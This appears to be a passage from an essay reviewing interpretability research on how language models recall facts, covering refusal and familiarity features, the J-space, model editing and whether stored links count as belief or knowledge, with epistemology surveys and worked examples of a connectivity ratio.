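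Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to find directions in Gemma 2 that distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names across several kinds of subject, including films, cities and athletes. Adding the "unknown" direction made a chat model refuse questions about familiar subjects, and adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about unfamiliar subjects. The directions also affected how much later heads attended to the name, so they seem to control the step that extracts an attribute as well as whether the model refuses.

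*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al.) traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for declining to answer are active by default when a user asks a question. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for a known answer suppress them, and the model says "basketball". When it is about Michael Batkin, an invented name, the features for declining stay active. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, the model named a sport for Batkin too.

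This mechanism can fail if the model recognises a name but hasn't stored the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. The researchers suggest that his familiar name suppressed the refusal, and the model then guessed something plausible. Calderon's results suggest that familiarity with a name may be a poor guide to whether a model can recall obscure facts. The retrieval account explains where the guess comes from, but a separate mechanism is needed to explain why the model gives it instead of refusing.

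### What a model can report and reason with

A model may be able to use a fact in its residual stream for one task but not for another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines this using the J-space, the word-related directions that the J-lens reveals in Claude.

Anthropic's researchers split the vector that represents a concept in Claude into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. In one experiment, they asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced the J-space part with another concept's, the new concept was among the top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest. In a separate test on two-step questions, replacing the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, compared with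 28% for the rest.

In another experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish while the J-space direction for "Spanish" was replaced with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. It must therefore represent the language in some other way that it can use for writing but not for answering questions.

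A model can also use a single J-space direction to answer several kinds of question. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language and continent. This is roughly what we would expect if later layers can look up different facts from the same representation of a subject. But across 192 trials with countries, animals, months and numbers, such swaps produced the right new answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked particularly badly for numbers, perhaps because the model represents numbers in a way the J-lens doesn't capture.

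The retrieval account explains how a fact gets into the stream, but not what makes it available for all these uses. Superposition doesn't explain this either, since the directions outside the J-space share the same stream. The account also needs to cover which directions later layers can read for which tasks.

Claude needs the J-space for two-step questions, but how much simple recall depends on it is unclear. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position across many layers barely changed Sonnet 4.5's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But its score on TriviaQA, where it had to produce the answer itself, fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

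One possibility is that the model needs the J-space to produce a fact but not to recognise it. Another is that trivia questions often describe their subject instead of naming it, so the model has to identify the subject first. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the experiment on questions that name the subject, once with multiple-choice options and once without.

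## Whether retrieval amounts to knowledge

A model that can name Tom Cruise's mother, but can't name her son when given her name, has stored something about the two of them. Whether it *knows* who Cruise's mother is depends on what knowledge requires, which retrieval experiments alone can't establish.

In the inference from retrieval to knowledge, the link between Michael Jordan and basketball in a model's weights counts as a belief that he plays basketball, and that belief counts as knowledge because it is true. Philosophers usually require more than true belief, because a lucky guess can be true. Many require justification, and some also require that the belief fit with the person's other beliefs.

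### Five definitions of knowledge

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions of knowledge from epistemology and worked out what each would require of a language model. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, how far they agreed with each definition.

| To know a fact is to have | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
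|---|---|---|
| A true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| A justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic state of knowing, which we can't analyse into belief and other parts | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| A true belief reached through intellectual virtue, by aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| A belief that leads to correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

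Among the philosophers, 11% thought that current language models know anything, and 54% thought they don't. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. More people in both groups thought that such models could know things in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). The samples are small (11% of the philosophers is about six people), and the models have improved a great deal since 2024.

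Whether a model knows a fact can depend on the definition of knowledge. When Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B about platypuses, it answered that they are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. The researchers' full version of the true-belief definition requires a model to believe everything that follows from a fact and nothing that contradicts it, so on that definition Llama doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. On the justification definition it does, because it gave correct reasons when asked to explain step by step. It also meets the prediction definition, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is right in nearly all cases.

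A zoologist might fail the strict test too. "Mammals don't lay eggs" is a normal thing to say about mammals in general, and it contradicts the facts about platypuses only if it means that no mammal lays eggs. People also don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so the strict definition would leave them with almost no knowledge.

Fierro and colleagues point out that most research on recall and editing uses a much weaker test. If a model fills in a blank correctly, researchers say it knows the fact, although the same model might give Germany's capital as Berlin for one wording of the prompt and Hamburg for another.

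### What a stored link means

Retrieval works the same way whether the answer is true or false. If a myth appears often enough in the training text, a model can store it in the same kind of weights as a fact. Beckmann therefore prefers the term "feature recall" to "factual recall" in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026). Human memory also holds errors and truths in the same kind of tissue, so this doesn't count against models in particular. But it does mean that nobody can tell whether a model knows something by examining the mechanism without also checking the answer against the world.

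Checking a stored link against the facts requires knowing what the link means. Michael Jordan retired for the last time in 2003, so "Michael Jordan plays basketball" is false today, while "Michael Jordan played basketball" is true. A weight that connects a Jordan feature to a basketball feature doesn't distinguish between the two statements.

Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that beliefs are attitudes to propositions, which can be true or false, and that a set of active concepts isn't a proposition. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, a system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or one not to.

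Beckmann and Queloz suggest how a network might supply some of the missing detail. An MLP layer can represent that the Golden Gate Bridge is not in Los Angeles by lowering the activation of the "Los Angeles" feature. The bridge opened in 1937, so a feature for the year 1900 might likewise block its usual link to San Francisco. They know of no test of this second idea.

Chalmers also discusses a method for decoding whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy. Separate probes find the name and the country, and another checks whether the model has bound the two together. The model does this by giving them matching values in a particular part of activation space. However, those facts came from the prompt. It would be useful to know whether a model binds "Michael Jordan" and "basketball" in a similar way after recalling the link from its weights.

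### Beliefs in the weights

You believe that Paris is the capital of France even while you are asleep. Philosophers call this a dispositional belief, as opposed to an occurrent one, which is a judgement you are actively making. Chalmers suggests that a neural network would have dispositional attitudes in its weights and occurrent ones in its activations.

Beckmann applies this to factual recall. The link from Jordan to basketball is always in the weights, and it produces an active feature when the prompt mentions Jordan. He offers the idea tentatively and leaves the details to later work. The idea fits the retrieval account well, and it would explain why a probe can't find a model's belief about Jordan while the model is processing a recipe.

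How much this establishes depends on how demanding a definition of "belief" we use. Chalmers allows for *generalized* propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. A model with a stored link could easily have such attitudes without having a mind, so attributing them to it is a weak claim.

Beckmann and Queloz make a stronger case, based on three levels of understanding. A model has *conceptual* understanding if a single feature unifies many descriptions of the same thing. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding if the links between its features match how things happen to be, as when it recalls Jordan's sport. It has *principled* understanding if it replaces memorised cases with a compact rule that covers them. One model can understand some things at a high level and handle others with crude shortcuts, so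 there is no single answer to whether it understands.

They also require that a feature affect the model's behaviour in the right way. When Anthropic's researchers fixed a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its own physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.

Their most detailed evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes could read the state of all 64 squares from its activations almost perfectly. When researchers changed the model's representation of a disc, it picked moves that were legal only on the changed board. This is strong evidence that the model represents the board and uses that representation. But Othello-GPT tracks a game in its prompt, and the rules connect each square to the others. Jordan's sport doesn't follow from any rule,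 so a model can recall it without a similar organisation. Even Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its board representation near the end of a game, perhaps because shortcuts were enough.

### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what an internal state would have to do to count as a belief. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work well. An economist can offer someone a dollar if one of two claims is true and see which claim they choose, but a language model can't spend a dollar and may not want one. Their four standards, which a state can meet to different degrees, are:

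- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right about questions on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it stays the same when we rephrase a sentence, and it respects logic when we negate sentences or join them.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in deciding what to output.

Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy instead of reasonableness, partly because accuracy is easier to test. It is hard to say which mistakes would be reasonable for a model trained on most of the internet. But accuracy is an awkward standard for models trained on invented biographies, because their answers match the training text but aren't true of any real person. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on artificial data.

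An internal state can meet one standard for belief without being a belief. An earlier team's probe separated true sentences from false ones with over 80% accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell to 40–60%, even when the probe had been trained on other negated sentences. The probe was apparently detecting something other than truth. Even a probe that passed this test might be detecting a property such as "most Westerners believe this", which matches truth on almost any list of uncontroversial facts.

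There is also some evidence against uniformity. Other researchers found that the direction separating true from false sentences about cities changed when the sentences were negated.

These standards concern a general marker of truth that a model could apply to any sentence. The retrieval account describes links from particular subjects to particular attributes and does not require such a marker. The evidence on recall best meets the standard of use, since swapping or removing an attribute often changes the model's answer. It meets the standard of coherence less well. Herrmann and Levinstein would expect a model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog to believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. A model with the reversal curse can fail a similar test by recalling a family relationship in one direction but not the other, although both directions describe the same fact.

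Decodable information isn't enough for belief. Chalmers distinguishes between theories on which a state's meaning comes from the information it carries and theories on which it comes from how the system uses the state. Probes test for information, while causal tracing relies almost entirely on use. Either method can mislead when used alone, because a probe can find an answer the model never gives, and an intervention can produce an answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Philosophers increasingly appeal to both information and use, which suggests that researchers should look for a state that passes both kinds of test.

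It is also unclear who would hold the belief. The same weights run in every conversation, so a dispositional belief stored in them would seem to belong to the model. But a single model can play a historian in one chat and a flat-earther in another. Beckmann and Butlin think the best candidates for a mind are the model as it runs in one conversation and two kinds of persona. If they are right, every character the model plays might be able to draw on the same stored link, but not all of them would believe it.

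### Recall or combination

Treating weights as stored beliefs also depends on how we read a matrix. Let x_i be the activation of input feature i, and w_ik the weight from that feature to output feature k. Then

y_k = sum over i of w_ik x_i

We can read this as combination. The weights into feature k describe a pattern, such as "Michael" together with "Jordan", and y_k measures how well the input fits it. But we can also write the whole output as

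y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

where w_i lists all the weights leaving input feature i. On this reading, each active input retrieves a stored list, and "Michael Jordan" retrieves "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls". The calculation is the same, so the algebra can't show that a layer is recalling something instead of detecting a pattern.

Beckmann accepts that the difference may be only one of interpretation. But he also suggests a way to make it measurable, the *connectivity ratio* of an output feature:

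CR_k = largest |w_ik| / sum over i of |w_ik|

A ratio near 1 means that a single input dominates, which suggests recall, and a ratio near 0 suggests combination. He also mentions a possible version that multiplies each weight by the current activation of its input. He didn't test either version on a trained model, but we can try them on some simple cases. Suppose that every intended weight is 1 and every active feature has strength 1:

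| Output feature | Ratio from weights alone | Ratio scaled by activations |
|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan", from "Michael" and "Jordan" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| An attribute of only one person | 1 | 1 |
| "Plays basketball", from 1,000 players, one of them active | 0.001 | 1 |
| An attribute of one person, with 10,000 interference weights of 0.01, 40 of them active | 0.01 | 0.71 |

Retrieving Jordan's sport is the standard example of factual recall, but the first version of the ratio classifies it as combination. The ratio is low partly because many people play basketball, which has nothing to do with how the model retrieves his sport, and partly because of interference weights.

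Scaling by activations fixes both problems, but the result still depends on the choice of features. If a learned dictionary splits the Jordan feature into two, each with half the activation, the ratio for "plays basketball" falls from 1 to 0.5 although the model hasn't changed. A layer that merely passes a feature along would also score 1. The scaled ratio might still be useful for sorting a network's operations, but it can't help with belief or knowledge, because a link from Jordan to baseball would score as high as the link to basketball.

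### Causes and reasons

A weight can explain why a model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan played, without being a reason to think that he played it. Chalmers draws a similar distinction between two ways researchers might record a model's thoughts. *Reason logging* would show which earlier attitudes support a conclusion, while *mechanism logging* would show which internal mechanisms produce it. Nearly all the evidence on factual recall is about mechanisms.

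Fierro and colleagues list several things that might count as a model's justification, including a training document that states the fact, a chain of reasoning that leads to it, or a well-calibrated probability. The reasoning is the easiest to obtain, but it often doesn't match how the model produced its answer. A training document is a better basis, although we usually can't find out from the model which document it was.

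The best argument for saying that models know things is that people often can't say where they learned a fact either, as with most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, count this as knowledge. Their view isn't among the five in the survey, but it is the one most likely to credit models with knowledge. Suppose a model was trained on mostly accurate text, stored the link from Michael Jordan to basketball, retrieves it however the question is worded, and declines to answer when it doesn't recognise a name. Its answer then seems about as well founded as something a person remembers from school.

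This argument has to be made one fact at a time, because models recall facts about obscure subjects much less reliably and sometimes guess. If a model says that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden only because her name sounds Swedish, its answer is correct but isn't knowledge. Fierro and colleagues suggest that mechanistic interpretability could help distinguish recall from guessing. This may be the most useful thing retrieval research can add to this question, since the definition of knowledge that philosophers in the survey liked best depends on how someone arrived at a belief.

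### Fitting in with other beliefs

Someone who learns that a friend has moved from Paris to Rome will also conclude that she now lives in Italy. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that research on editing assumes models should revise their beliefs in this way. But philosophers disagree about how even people should revise their beliefs. If we learned that Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, it wouldn't be obvious whether to conclude that both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else.

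Models may not have beliefs to revise. Hase and colleagues point out that a model could be more like a simulator of the many writers whose text it was trained on, or like a database, which does not aim to keep its contents consistent. Training models to answer truthfully makes them more like agents with views of their own, but nobody knows by how much. Ordinary training also uses a fixed body of text, so it gives a model no practice at revising what it has learned. There may therefore be no existing revision process for an edit to trigger.

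To test whether editing one fact also updates a model's answers about related facts, researchers trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on artificial text containing 100,000 facts. Some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person had studied affected their probable occupation. The researchers then edited individual facts and compared the model's answers with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which updates its probabilities based on evidence. The model always gave the new answer to the edited prompt. When the edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, the model got that question right only 1% of the time.

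The standard was demanding, though. The text also stated people's occupations directly, so a reader who had often seen Grace Stone Coates described as a Hollywood producer could reasonably go on believing it after learning that she went to a different university. The Bayesian reasoner changed its answer to "politician" because the researchers had built in the assumption that her occupation depended only on her education.

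A clearer failure is that the edit worked for the new sentence about her education but not for the same sentence with "is true" added. The model's probabilities were already incoherent before the edits, so the editing method wasn't the only cause. Hase and colleagues note that a larger model with some logical ability might do better.

Complete coherence is too much to require of anyone, and the fact that an athlete plays a certain sport has few consequences. It seems fairer to test only the obvious consequences. Fierro and colleagues ask, for example, whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami.

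### What each conclusion would need

To show that a model *stores information* about a fact, researchers have to keep the answer out of the prompt and rule out general cues, such as the sound of a name. Models trained on random facts about invented people easily pass this test. Researchers don't have to find where the information is stored, or show that the model can use it for more than one kind of question.

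To show that a model has belief-like states, researchers would need to find a state with specific content, including the relation it describes and whether the model affirms or denies it. The state would also have to guide several kinds of behaviour. For instance, researchers could find the state for "Michael Jordan played basketball" while a model completes that sentence, then reverse it while the model judges whether the sentence is true or picks former athletes to coach a basketball team. If the reversal changed only the completed sentence, "association" would be a better word than "belief". Researchers would also have to say whether the belief belongs to the model, to one conversation or to a persona.

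To show that a model *knows* a fact, researchers would need to establish that the belief is true, choose a definition of knowledge, and show that the model arrived at the belief in the right way. One useful experiment would test whether a model responds to evidence or only to repetition. Researchers could train it on claims from two invented sources, one usually right and the other usually wrong, and then repeat new claims from both equally often. A model that responds only to repetition should assert both sets of new claims equally readily. If the model could instead report what each source had claimed but asserted only the reliable source's claims as fact, it would be responding to evidence. Hase and colleagues cite an encouraging result by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in which models sometimes learned more during fine-tuning from the kind of data that was more useful for predicting later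 data.
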